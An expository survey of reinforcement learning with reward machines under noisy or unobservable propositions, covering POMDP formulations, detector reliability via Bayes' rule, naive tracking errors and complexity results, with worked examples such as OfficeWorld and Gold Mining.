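# Reinforcement learning with reward machines under noisy or unobservable propositions

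## Reward machines and the event detectors they depend on

A reward machine is a finite automaton that defines the reward in a reinforcement learning problem, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The automaton has a few states, one for each stage of a task. It moves between them when named events occur in the environment, such as a robot picking up coffee or reaching the office, and some of these moves give a reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that somebody has to program every reward function, even for a robot in the real world, yet the agent can usually only query that program as a black box. With a reward machine, the agent can see the stages of its task and use them to learn faster.

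Most work on reward machines assumes a function that reports events without error. A real robot relies on cameras and classifiers that make mistakes, and some events leave no trace it can observe. The robot can then lose track of which stage of the task it has reached, and so of what to do next.

### Decision processes and rewards that depend on history

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is the set of environment states and A is the set of actions. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. The discount factor γ ∈ (0, 1] sets how much later rewards count. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from time t is the discounted sum r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, and the agent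 looks for a policy with the highest expected return. The agent does not know p, so it has to find this policy by acting.

"Markov" means that the present state carries everything relevant about the past. Many ordinary tasks have rewards that break this condition. A standard example is the coffee task in OfficeWorld, a small grid environment that Toro Icarte and colleagues used in 2018 and that researchers still use. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 12 by 9 cells. Some cells hold a coffee machine, the mail, an office, a decoration or one of four marked places, A to D. The agent observes its own coordinates and moves up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for completing the task, which requires going to a coffee machine and then to the office, and 0 for everything else.

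The last step, down from cell (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4), should give a reward of 1 if the agent has been to a coffee machine and 0 if it has not. The reward depends on the history, but the state, action and next state are the same in both cases, so no function r(s, a, s′) can give the correct reward in both.

### The machine and its labels

A reward machine supplies the missing memory. In the form that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, call a simple reward machine, it is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, AP, δ_u, δ_r⟩:

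- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, outside U, which end the task.
- AP is a finite set of propositions, each a yes-or-no statement about an event or condition in the environment, such as "the agent is at a coffee machine".
- δ_u : U × 2^AP → U ∪ F is the transition function, which gives the next machine state.
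- δ_r : U × 2^AP → ℝ is the reward function, which gives a number to pay.

A label is the set of propositions in AP that hold at a given time step, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. The labelling function L : S × A × S → 2^AP connects the machine to the environment by assigning a label to every transition. When the machine is in state u and the agent's action a takes the environment from s to s′, the machine moves to u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)) and outputs the reward δ_r(u, L(s, a, s′)).

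The 2018 definition differed slightly. It had no terminal states, its transitions could output a reward function instead of a number, and its labelling function used only the environment state the agent had reached. In the 2020 paper, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022, the label can also depend on the action. This matters for events like digging, which require the agent to take a particular action as well as be in the right place.

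The coffee task needs two machine states, u₀ (the agent has no coffee) and u₁ (it has coffee), and a terminal state for success, u_A. Toro Icarte and colleagues also end the episode with no reward if the agent steps on a decoration, which breaks it. Each arrow between states carries a logical formula over the propositions, and the machine follows the arrow whose formula the current label satisfies. If the label satisfies none of the outgoing formulas, the machine stays in its current state. The formula from u₀ to u₁, for example, is "coffee and not office and not decoration".

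Parac and colleagues trace one short history through this machine. The agent starts at (4, 6), right beside a coffee machine:

| Step | Move | Cell reached | Label | Machine state after the label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (4, 6) | { } | u₀ | – |
| 1 | left | (3, 6) | {coffee} | u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right | (4, 6) | { } | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | down | (4, 5) | { } | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | down | (4, 4) | {office} | u_A | 1 |

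The agent visits cell (4, 6) twice, and the label is empty both times. The machine is in u₀ on the first visit and u₁ on the second, and this state is the only memory the task requires.

A reward machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the current transition. With more states, it can express rewards that depend on the past, provided a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish the relevant histories. This covers sequences, loops, conditions and safety constraints. A reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has ever visited a cell.

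### Why ordinary algorithms then work

Put the environment state and the machine state together as a pair (s, u). The cell above the office now appears as two different states, ((4, 5), u₀) and ((4, 5), u₁), and the step down pays 0 from one and 1 from the other. Nothing about the earlier path matters any more. While the task is still running, the enlarged process has these transition probabilities and rewards:

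p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δ_r(u, L(s, a, s′))

Pairing the environment state s with the reward machine state u gives a Markov decision process in which any policy π(a | s, u) earns the same expected return as in the original environment with the machine attached. Any algorithm for Markov decision processes therefore applies, and any guarantee that it reaches an optimal policy carries over.

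Q-learning is the simplest case. It keeps a table of estimates q(s, u, a) of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in the pair (s, u) and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the entry q(s, u, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), with the maximum taken over the next actions a′. For the coffee task, the table has 864 entries (108 cells × 2 machine states × 4 actions), twice as many as the grid alone would need. The estimates lead to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent tries every action in every pair infinitely often and the learning rate α shrinks suitably.

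Knowing the machine also lets the agent reuse its experience. Suppose it enters the office before it has any coffee. With plain Q-learning over pairs, the agent learns only that the office is a poor place to look for coffee. But it can use δ_u and δ_r to work out that the same step in u₁ would have led to success and a reward of 1, and update that entry too. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these extra updates counterfactual experiences. The 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines, does the same with one table per machine state, and both versions converge to an optimal policy when the tables are exact.

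Every formula in this scheme takes the label L(s, a, s′) as an input. The agent uses the label to determine which pair it is in, to compute the reward, and to make each counterfactual update. A wrong label can therefore distort the estimates for several machine states at once, including states the agent was not in.

### What the labelling function has to deliver

The scheme assumes that the agent can consult a labelling function after every step. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object to the manual work this requires. Standard environments output a state and a reward but no labels, so the user has to write a labelling function for each environment and task. The function must be general enough to serve many tasks yet specific enough for the current one. A reward machine cannot even reward reaching a particular cell unless the function has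 an event for that cell. Krug and Neider replace the labels on the machine's arrows with formulas about the environment state, such as bounds on coordinates. This saves the user work but assumes that the agent reads the environment state correctly, so it does not help an agent with inadequate sensors.

The scheme also assumes that the labels are right. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car that loses reward for driving through a red light. Slush on the camera lens, glare from the sun or a truck in front can keep the car from judging correctly whether "red light" is true. Such an agent has only a detector, meaning any fallible source of information about propositions, such as a sensor, an image classifier or a general model that answers questions about pictures. The labelling function still exists, in the sense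 that there is a fact about whether the light was red, but the agent has no access to it.

One wrong label is enough to make the agent's record of the task wrong. If the coffee detector fires by mistake at cell (4, 6), where the coffee history starts, an agent that trusts the detection moves its copy of the machine to u₁. A good policy for u₁ heads for the office, so the agent goes down to (4, 5) and then to (4, 4). The detector labels both cells correctly. On the last step, the agent's copy reads {office} in state u₁, moves to u_A and outputs a reward of 1. The machine that reads the true labels stays in u₀ throughout and outputs 0. Two of the three detections were correct, but the agent's copy records the task as finished even though the agent never picked up the coffee.

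The later, correct labels did not repair the error, because the next machine state depends only on the previous one and the new label. If the agent had happened to cross a real coffee machine on its way, the true state would also have moved to u₁ and the two copies would have agreed again. In general, the copies disagree until some label sends both to the same state, and until then the policy chooses actions for the wrong stage of the task. The opposite error, where the detector misses a real coffee machine, is milder in this particular reward machine, because an agent that already has coffee goes looking for more and mostly loses time.

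### Misread events and hidden events

Whether a better detector can fix labeling errors depends on their cause. The agent may mislabel a proposition even though its observations determine whether it holds, and a better detector would fix such errors. If the observations don't determine this, no detector can eliminate the errors.

Gold Mining, a small grid problem, belongs to the curable kind. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, use it as their running example. (Their 2022 paper adapted an earlier version from work by Corazza, Gavran and Neider.) A robot on a grid of 4 by 4 cells must dig up at least one chunk of gold and bring it to a depot in the bottom-left corner. The right-hand column holds gold. Two cells in the second column hold iron pyrite, which is worthless and looks like gold. The robot cannot reliably tell the two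 apart, and Li and colleagues mark each cell with the probability the robot assigns to finding gold there:

| Column, from the left | What the cells hold | Robot's probability of gold |
|---|---|---|
| First | the depot in the bottom cell, nothing in the others | 0 in all four |
| Second | iron pyrite in the two middle cells | 0.6 in one pyrite cell and 0.3 in the other, 0 elsewhere |
| Third | nothing | 0 in all four |
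| Fourth | gold in all four cells | 0.8 in all four |

The proposition "gold" holds when the robot digs in the right-hand column, and "depot" holds when it is in the corner cell. The reward machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot digs up gold. Reaching the depot ends the episode, with a reward of 1 if the machine is in u₁ and 0 if it is in u₀, so a robot that brings back pyrite can't try again.

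The robot always knows which cell it is in, and the cell and the action together determine whether "gold" is true. A correct list of sixteen cells would therefore be a perfect detector, but the robot's list is wrong, most seriously at the pyrite cell, to which it assigns 0.6.

In Traffic Light, another environment in the 2024 paper, an agent drives along a road to collect a package and bring it home, and receives a delayed penalty if it runs a red light. Its only camera faces forwards, so if the agent reverses into the intersection, the light does not appear in the image and even a perfect classifier could not determine its colour. The agent may be able to estimate from earlier observations how likely red was, but it cannot know the label. Such an environment is a partially observable decision process, in which observations need not reveal the state.

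The labels can still be observable when the environment is only partially observable. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues study a building with three rooms and a hallway, where pressing a button makes a cookie appear in either the red room or the blue one. The agent sees only the room it is in, so after pressing the button it does not know where the cookie is. However, the labelling function can compute propositions such as "there is a cookie in this room" and "the agent just pressed the button" from the agent's observations, so the agent can follow its reward machine without error even though it cannot see the other rooms. By contrast, whether "the car ran a red light" is true depends on the colour of the light even when the camera is not pointing at it, so observations may not be enough to determine the label.

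## The task as a decision problem with hidden progress

An agent that cannot see the true labels may not know which state its reward machine is in, and therefore how far it has progressed on the task, even if it can see the rest of its environment. The standard model for acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Li and colleagues (2024) write a reward machine with unreliable labels as a POMDP, which makes it possible to prove what the best behaviour is and whether a better detector would change it.

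### Acting without seeing the state

A POMDP is a tuple ⟨S, O, A, p, r, ω, μ⟩. The states S, actions A, transition probabilities p and rewards r are those of an ordinary Markov decision process. O is a set of observations, ω(o | s) is the probability of observing o in state s, and μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s. At step t the agent receives only an observation o_t of the state s_t and chooses an action a_t, and the environment then moves to s_{t+1}. If the observation always equals the state, the process is an ordinary Markov decision process.

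Several states can produce the same observation, so a good policy may need the whole history h_t = (o₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}, o_t) and takes the form π(a_t | h_t). An agent that knows p and ω can compress the history. It keeps a probability b_t(s) for every environment state and updates it after each step with Bayes' rule:

b_{t+1}(s′) ∝ ω(o_{t+1} | s′) Σ_s p(s′ | s, a_t) b_t(s)

The sum predicts where the action leads, and ω(o_{t+1} | s′) gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. Because b_t retains everything in the history that matters for the future, the agent can treat it as the state of a new, fully observed process. An optimal policy for that process is also optimal for the POMDP. However, b_t can take a continuum of values even with only two hidden states, so a table of estimates like the one for the coffee task no longer works.

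### The Noisy Reward Machine Environment

Li and colleagues define a Noisy Reward Machine Environment as a tuple ⟨E, R, L, M⟩:

- E is a POMDP without its reward function.
- R is a reward machine, which the agent knows.
- L is the true labelling function, which the agent cannot consult.
- M : H → Z is an "abstraction model", which turns the history so far into a feature z_t = M(h_t). H is the set of all histories.

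The abstraction model is a detector that may be wrong and can output a label, a probability for each label, or a probability for each machine state. The agent looks for a policy π(a_t | h_t, z₀, …, z_t) that maximizes expected return in true reward. During training, somebody with access to the true labels has to supply the agent with the true rewards, but the trained policy runs without the true labels or rewards.

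Other versions hide less from the agent. In their 2022 workshop paper, Li and colleagues let the agent observe the environment state and hid only the machine state. Parac and colleagues also assume observed states. In their "noisy labelled Markov decision process", a probabilistic labelling function takes a single transition and returns a probability for each proposition. They assume that each probability depends only on that proposition's own sensor, and that the agent always knows whether the episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a human supervisor judges the result. The 2024 framework needs neither assumption, and its detector can use the whole history.

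### The same problem as a POMDP over pairs

Li and colleagues' first theorem is that every Noisy Reward Machine Environment is equivalent to a POMDP whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. Its actions and observations are those of E. Its transition probabilities p′ and rewards r′ are the ones already given for an agent with true labels: the machine state moves to δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the reward is δ_r(u, L(s, a, s′)). Only the starting probabilities and the observation function are new:

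μ′(s, u) = μ(s) if u = u₀, and 0 otherwise

ω′(o | (s, u)) = ω(o | s)

The observation depends on s alone, so the agent never sees u directly. In Gold Mining, digging in the right-hand column moves the pair (s, u) from (cell, u₀) to (cell, u₁), while digging up pyrite leaves it at (cell, u₀). Either way, the robot next observes only the cell it is in.

Two problems are equivalent in this sense if their policies match up so that matched policies behave identically after every history and earn the same expected return. The proof has three steps:

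1. Take any policy π(a_t | h_t, z₀, …, z_t) for the Noisy Reward Machine Environment. Each z_i equals M(h_i), and h_i is the beginning of h_t, so h_t determines all the detector outputs. The policy π′(a_t | h_t) = π(a_t | h_t, M(h₀), …, M(h_t)) therefore chooses the same actions in the POMDP.
2. Any policy for the POMDP also works in the Noisy Reward Machine Environment, where it ignores the detector.
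3. Matched policies produce the same environment states and observations with the same probabilities, because p and ω are the same. The second half of the pair moves exactly as the machine does when it reads the true labels, so the rewards agree at every step.

The detector M is not part of the POMDP, so replacing it with another abstraction model M′ does not change the optimal behaviour, which is the second theorem. This holds even if M′ always gives the same output, because an agent with M′ could compute M(h_t) itself and act on that.

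This result depends on M being a function of what the agent already observes. Adding a second camera supplies new observations, which changes O and ω and can raise the best achievable return. Readings from the sensors that Parac and colleagues model would also count as new observations in Li and colleagues' framework, because those sensors fire at random with fixed error rates and can give different readings for two identical transitions.

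### What hiding the labels costs

The third theorem compares an agent that never sees labels with one that sees the true label σ_t = L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) after every action. If E is fully observed, the two can do equally well. The history contains every s_t, a_t and s_{t+1}, so the past labels are a function f(h_t) of the history. A policy without labels can therefore exactly match any policy π′(a_t | h_t, σ₀, …, σ_{t−1}) that uses them, by setting π(a_t | h_t) = π′(a_t | h_t, f(h_t)). In Gold Mining, the agent without labels goes to a cell in the right-hand column, digs once and heads for the depot.

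If E is only partially observed, the labels can help the agent a great deal. Li and colleagues prove this with an environment that has two states, s⁰ and s¹, which are equally likely at the start and never change. The agent always receives the same observation. It has two actions, a⁰ and a¹, and receives a reward of 1 when the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. They use a single proposition A, "the state is s⁰". Since the reward also depends on the action, a reward machine for this task needs a second proposition B, "the agent took a⁰". One machine state is then enough, with a reward of 1 when A and B have the same truth value and 0 otherwise.

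Without labels, the agent learns nothing, and every action has an even chance of being right. Its expected return is 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ). With labels, the first action is still a guess, but the label that follows reveals the state, and the agent earns 1 on every later step. Its expected return is 0.5 + γ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, the two returns are 5 and 9.5. (The example assumes that the agent does not see its rewards while acting, since the first reward would reveal the state just as well.)

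The machine in this example has only one state, so the agent always knows the machine state. The labels are valuable because they reveal the environment state. An agent that can't observe the labels can therefore lack information about its environment as well as its progress.

### When the machine serves as the memory

The argument for fully observed environments requires only that the history determine the labels. The history also determines them in the cookie task, a POMDP for which Toro Icarte and colleagues define the labelling function on observations, L : O × A × O → 2^AP. In this task, the machine helps the agent remember what it can no longer see.

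The agent in this task earns 1 each time it eats the cookie. A reward machine with one state could pay that reward, but would remember nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a machine with four states:

- u₀: there is no cookie.
- u₁: the cookie is in the red room or the blue room.
- u₂: the cookie is in the red room.
- u₃: the cookie is in the blue room.

Pressing the button moves the machine to u₁. If the agent then enters the red room and finds no cookie, the machine moves to u₃. Back in the hallway, the agent's observation doesn't indicate where the cookie is, but the machine state does.

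They call a machine "perfect" for a POMDP if the current observation and machine state predict the next step as well as the full history does:

Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t | o₀, a₀, …, o_t, a_t) = Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t | o_t, u_t, a_t)

An optimal policy over pairs (o, u) is then optimal for the whole POMDP. If the distribution b_t can take only finitely many values, a perfect machine exists for some choice of labelling function.

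Even with a machine like this, partial observability weakens the counterfactual updates that make reward machines efficient. Suppose the agent enters the red room and finds the cookie there. This cannot happen in u₃, where the cookie is in the blue room, so updating u₃'s estimates with this experience would bias them.

In Li and colleagues' framework, the machine state can itself be hidden. The agent then needs some other memory to estimate it.

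### Why the detector still matters for learning

The theorem about abstraction models compares the best policies among all functions of the history, but it does not provide a way to find them. With true labels, an agent in Gold Mining needs a table of 160 estimates (16 cells × 2 machine states × 5 actions). Without labels or a detector, the agent has to learn from histories, and five actions allow 9,765,625 different ten-step action sequences.

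The true reward gives the robot little help. A robot that digs in four places and receives a reward of 1 at the depot doesn't know which dig produced the gold. If it receives 0, it knows that all four failed, but only after the episode has ended. A good detector estimates whether each dig produced gold right after the dig. The robot already knows its reward machine. It lacks only the link between its observations and the machine's inputs, which the detector estimates.

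The detector also matters when the policy has limited memory. A policy with unlimited memory can recompute anything from the history, but a small network that sees only the latest observation and z_t depends on what z_t contains. In experiments by Li and colleagues, agents that had memory but did not use the machine's structure made little progress in any of four environments. The best detector-based method did about as well as an agent given the true labels.

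### Why a belief about progress is not enough

With true labels, the policy π(a | s, u) needs only the environment state s and the machine state u. Without them, the agent can replace u with a belief ũ, which gives a probability to each machine state, and use the policy π(a | s, ũ), but this can discard information it needs.

In Gold Mining, for example, one can represent the robot's uncertainty about the gold in a POMDP by adding the map of the gold to the hidden state. Each of six cells may or may not hold gold, so there are 64 possible maps.

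Suppose the robot treats the cells as independent and assigns each cell in the right-hand column a probability of 0.8. Compare two histories that both end in the bottom cell of that column:

| What the robot did | Belief that it has gold | Belief after digging in the bottom cell now |
|---|---|---|
| Dug in the cell above, then moved down | 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 |
| Moved down without digging above, then dug in the bottom cell | 0.8 | 0.8 |

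In the first history, the robot should dig. In the second, digging again in the same cell is useless, so the robot should try a different one. Li and colleagues subtract 0.02 from the reward for each move, so going up one cell and back loses 0.04, much less than the 0.16 gained in expected reward. But s and ũ are identical in the two histories, so a policy π(a | s, ũ) must choose each action with the same probability in both.

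A distribution over the complete hidden state would distinguish them, because it records that the robot has gold if the cell where it dug contains gold. The belief over machine states keeps only the total probability and loses this connection. In the two-state example, there is only one machine state, so ũ never changes and carries no information.

Li and colleagues therefore give the policy the history as well, writing it as π(a_t | h_t, ũ_t). In Gold Mining, they replace the full history with six yes-or-no features, one for each suspect cell, that record whether the robot has dug there. In environments with images, a recurrent neural network summarises the history.

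### Three meanings of an uncertain proposition

Suppose a proposition holds at some place with probability 0.8, and a robot goes there twice. The chance that the proposition held at least once depends on the source of the uncertainty. If its truth value is drawn independently on each visit, the chance is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If its truth value is fixed but unknown, the chance is still 0.8. If its truth value depends on a hidden state that may change between visits, the chance can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.

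*LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) studies a robot that may find its parking space taken or its road congested when it arrives. The robot's task is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for goals that extend over time, such as "keep returning to A and never enter B". Each time the robot reaches a region v, each proposition q holds there with a known probability P(v, q), independently of earlier visits and of the other propositions. Ding, Smith and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the propositions change faster than the robot travels.

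Because the robot sees on arrival which propositions hold, Ding and colleagues can use pairs (v, Z) as states, where Z is the set of propositions that hold at v. The probability of moving from (v, Z) to (v′, Z′) is the probability of reaching v′, times P(v′, q) for every q in Z′, times 1 − P(v′, q) for every q outside Z′. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process. In their example, a robot patrols a building, and one of the events it must observe occurs with probability 0.8 on each visit. The model has 15 (v, Z) pairs, and combining it with a 52-state automaton for the task gives 780 states. Solving a linear program then gives the best policy.

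Later work calls such models probabilistically labelled Markov decision processes. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019) states that the robot knows its current state and label at all times. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020), the agent does not know the label probabilities in advance but observes each label. In all these models, the agent knows how much progress it has made, though its future progress is uncertain.

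*Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) uses almost the same name for a different model, in which each location has one fixed but unknown label. The probabilities describe what the robot currently knows about that label, and they change when the robot discovers it. Gold Mining also has fixed labels, but digging does not reveal whether it produced gold.

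A multiple-environment Markov decision process models this kind of ignorance as a finite set of decision processes with the same states, where the agent doesn't know which one it is in. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, illustrate it with a deck missing one card. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired, then must name the missing card. A player who waits until all 51 other cards have appeared wins with probability 1. If the player must instead identify a duplicate card in the deck, the best available guess is the card that has appeared most often. Longer sampling brings the chance of winning as close to 1 as desired, but never to 1.

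The model evaluates a policy by its performance in the worst candidate environment and assigns no probabilities to the candidates, so it is not a special case of a POMDP. With a probability for each candidate, the problem becomes a POMDP in which part of the hidden state never changes. The model also assumes that the agent sees its current state. If that state includes the machine state, the model suits a robot that learns each label on arrival, but not the gold-mining robot.

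The true labels can depend on a hidden state. In Traffic Light, the colour of the light changes whether or not the camera is facing it. In Kitchen, another of Li and colleagues' environments, the agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving the house once three chores are done. Each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, but the agent starts in the foyer and can't see into the kitchen. It learns nothing by waiting there, but it can open the door to see which chores remain, for a penalty of 0.05. An agent with the true labels would know without looking, so in the one episode out of 27 where all three chores are already done, it could leave at once and avoid the penalty. The third theorem allows for such a gap in reward between the two agents, though here it is tiny.

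These distinctions affect tracking and exploration. A method that treats a fixed proposition as if it were redrawn each time becomes more confident whenever it repeats the same observation. A robot that knows its propositions are fixed can learn their values one place at a time and decide where to look next.

### How hard the problem is

*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2026) summarises the main results for maximising expected reward over a fixed number of steps. For ordinary Markov decision processes, an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. If the agent observes nothing, the problem is NP-complete. For general POMDPs it is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers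 expect both problems to take more than polynomial time in the worst case. With discounted rewards and no time limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a given value.

Noisy Reward Machine Environments are in general as hard as POMDPs, because any POMDP can be written as one using a single-state machine and propositions that name the hidden state and the action, as in the two-state example. If the environment is fully observed and the designer knows the labelling function, the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process over pairs of environment state and machine state.

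The undecidability result concerns the exact value, so it doesn't rule out approximate planning. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 917 steps adds less than 0.01 to the return, so a planner can ignore it. Even with this fixed number of steps, a good approximate solution can be hard to find. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed fraction of the optimum for every POMDP, unless P = PSPACE, which most researchers think is false. They add that fast algorithms may still come close on many individual problems.

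Bovy and colleagues prove that the problem with a fixed number of steps remains PSPACE-hard even if the agent sees the true state with probability 1/2 at each step. The complexity drops to NP-complete if the agent sees either the full state or nothing at each step, because it then needs to remember only the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since.

Success on a temporal-logic goal can depend on an infinite future. Ding and colleagues wrote in 2011 that controlling a POMDP for such goals was an open problem, and most answers since then have been negative. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reachability goals, which require the agent to reach a target at least once, from parity goals, a general form that can express every LTL formula. Delivering coffee is a reachability goal whose targets are the pairs (s, u_A). The table compares general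 POMDPs with multiple-environment processes and with "revealing" POMDPs, where every visited state has some chance of producing an observation that identifies it. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

| Question | General POMDP | Revealing POMDP | Multiple-environment process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach a target with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | in EXPTIME | PSPACE-complete |
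| Can it reach a target with probability as close to 1 as desired? | undecidable | in EXPTIME | in PSPACE |
| Can it satisfy a parity goal with probability 1? | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| What is the highest probability of satisfying a parity goal, approximately? | undecidable | in EXPTIME | solvable in doubly exponential memory |

The figures for multiple-environment processes come from Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues and from *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen and colleagues, 2024). They suggest that an unknown but fixed fact is easier to handle than a hidden state that changes.

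Limiting the agent to finite memory also makes some problems decidable. In *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) proved that an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether a finite-memory policy satisfies a parity goal with probability 1. Asadi and colleagues report that the approximation question remains undecidable even with finite memory.

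Most research on reinforcement learning with LTL goals avoids these difficulties by assuming the true labels are known. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for training one agent on many LTL tasks, makes the same assumption and leaves uncertain labels to future work.

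## What happens when detections are taken as facts

Naive tracking is the simplest way to use a fallible detector. It treats the detector's reports as true labels and updates the reward machine accordingly. It requires no probabilities, and any method that assumes true labels becomes naive tracking when it is used with a real sensor. However, one wrong label can leave the reward machine in the wrong state, and even very accurate detectors often produce wrong labels when the event they look for is rare.

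### How often a detection is real

A detector for a single proposition has a sensitivity, the probability that it fires when the proposition is true, and a specificity, the probability that it does not fire when the proposition is false. It can therefore make two kinds of error: a false positive, where it fires although the proposition is false, with probability 1 − specificity in that case, and a false negative, where it misses a true proposition, with probability 1 − sensitivity.

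Neither number tells the agent how likely it is that an event really happened, given that the detector fired. That also depends on the prior, which is how often the proposition holds in the first place. The detector can fire because the proposition is true and it noticed, or because the proposition is false and it made a mistake. Bayes' rule divides the probability of the first case by the total:

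P(true | fires) = (sensitivity × prior) / (sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior))

Parac and colleagues apply this to the coffee sensor in OfficeWorld. Two of the 108 cells hold a coffee machine, so the prior is 2/108, and they set sensitivity and specificity to 0.99. In 10,800 steps spread evenly over the grid, the agent would be at a coffee machine on 200, and the sensor would fire on 198 of those. It would also fire by mistake on 106 of the other 10,600 steps. A detection is therefore real with probability 198/304, or 0.651. For the office, which occupies a single cell, the same calculation gives 0.481, so a detection is more likely to be wrong than right.

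The coffee sensor is much more reliable when it does not fire, because the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is then only 0.0002.

When an event is rare, the probability that a detection is real depends much more on the sensor's specificity than on its sensitivity. Raising the coffee sensor's sensitivity from 0.99 to 1 increases this probability from 0.651 to 0.654, while raising its specificity to 0.999 increases it to 0.949.

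The prior also depends on what the agent does. If a trained agent walks straight to the coffee machine and spends one step in five there, a detection from the same sensor is real with probability 0.961. Detections are far less reliable for an agent that is still wandering around the grid.

The probability that a detection is real can also depend on what the detector reports for other propositions. *RM-VLM* (2026), which uses a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) as the detector for a reward machine, gives an example where the agent has to reach a red object. Every object has a colour and a shape. The prior probability of no object is 58/64, and each of the six combinations of colour and shape has a prior of 1/64. For each proposition, the model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If the model reports "red" but no shape, the probability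 that the detection is real is 0.37 based on the colour alone. But a real red object would also have a shape, which the model must have missed, and taking this into account lowers the probability to 0.06. Naive tracking treats the detection as fact and moves the machine straight to success.

### How one wrong label affects every later step

Li and colleagues define naive tracking for a detector M : H → 2^AP, which outputs one label for each history. The agent keeps a tracked machine state û and updates it with the machine's own transition function:

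û₀ = u₀, and û_t = δ_u(û_{t−1}, M(h_t)) for t ≥ 1

The true machine state follows the same rule, with the true label in place of M(h_t). The agent does not record how uncertain earlier detections were. As in the coffee example, after a mistake the tracked state û and the true state u remain different until a label σ sends both to the same next state, so that δ_u(û, σ) = δ_u(u, σ).

A later correct label can make the tracked state match the true state again, but whether the agent receives that label depends on its policy, and a false positive tends to steer the agent away from it. In the OfficeWorld task of visiting A, B, C and D in order, suppose the detector reports A by mistake. The tracked state is now u₁, while the true state is still u₀. A real visit to A would make the two states match again, but the policy for u₁ heads for B. At B, the tracked state advances to u₂ and the true state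 stays at u₀. If the agent then visits C and D without crossing A, its record shows a finished task, even though it has made no true progress and only one label was wrong.

A missed event is less harmful here, as it was in the coffee task. If the detector misses A when the agent reaches it, the agent keeps looking for A, and the next successful detection moves the tracked state to u₁, which is already the true state.

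An agent whose detector outputs probabilities can still use naive tracking if it treats every proposition above some cut-off as true. Li and colleagues do this in Gold Mining with a cut-off of 0.5. The resulting labels are wrong in only one of the sixteen cells, the pyrite cell to which the robot assigns a 0.6 probability of gold. A robot that digs there moves its tracked state to u₁ and takes worthless rock to the depot.

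A better detector cannot always correct naive tracking. Li and colleagues call a tracking method consistent if some ideal detector would make it output exactly Pr(u_t | h_t), the correct probability of each machine state given the history. Naive tracking is consistent when the agent observes the environment state, because the history then determines every label, but it may not be under partial observability. Their counterexample reuses the environment with two equally likely hidden states, s⁰ and s¹, that the agent cannot tell apart. This time the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ if the hidden state is s⁰. The correct belief after the first step is one half for each machine state, but naive tracking outputs a single state with any detector.

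### How false progress accumulates

Suppose a reward machine advances when a detector signals an event. If the event has not happened and the detector has a false-positive rate f on every step, independently of earlier steps, the probability of at least one false advance within T steps is 1 − (1 − f)^T. For f = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The probability passes one half at step 69.

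| False-positive rate per step | Within 20 steps | Within 100 steps | Within 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | 63% | 99% |
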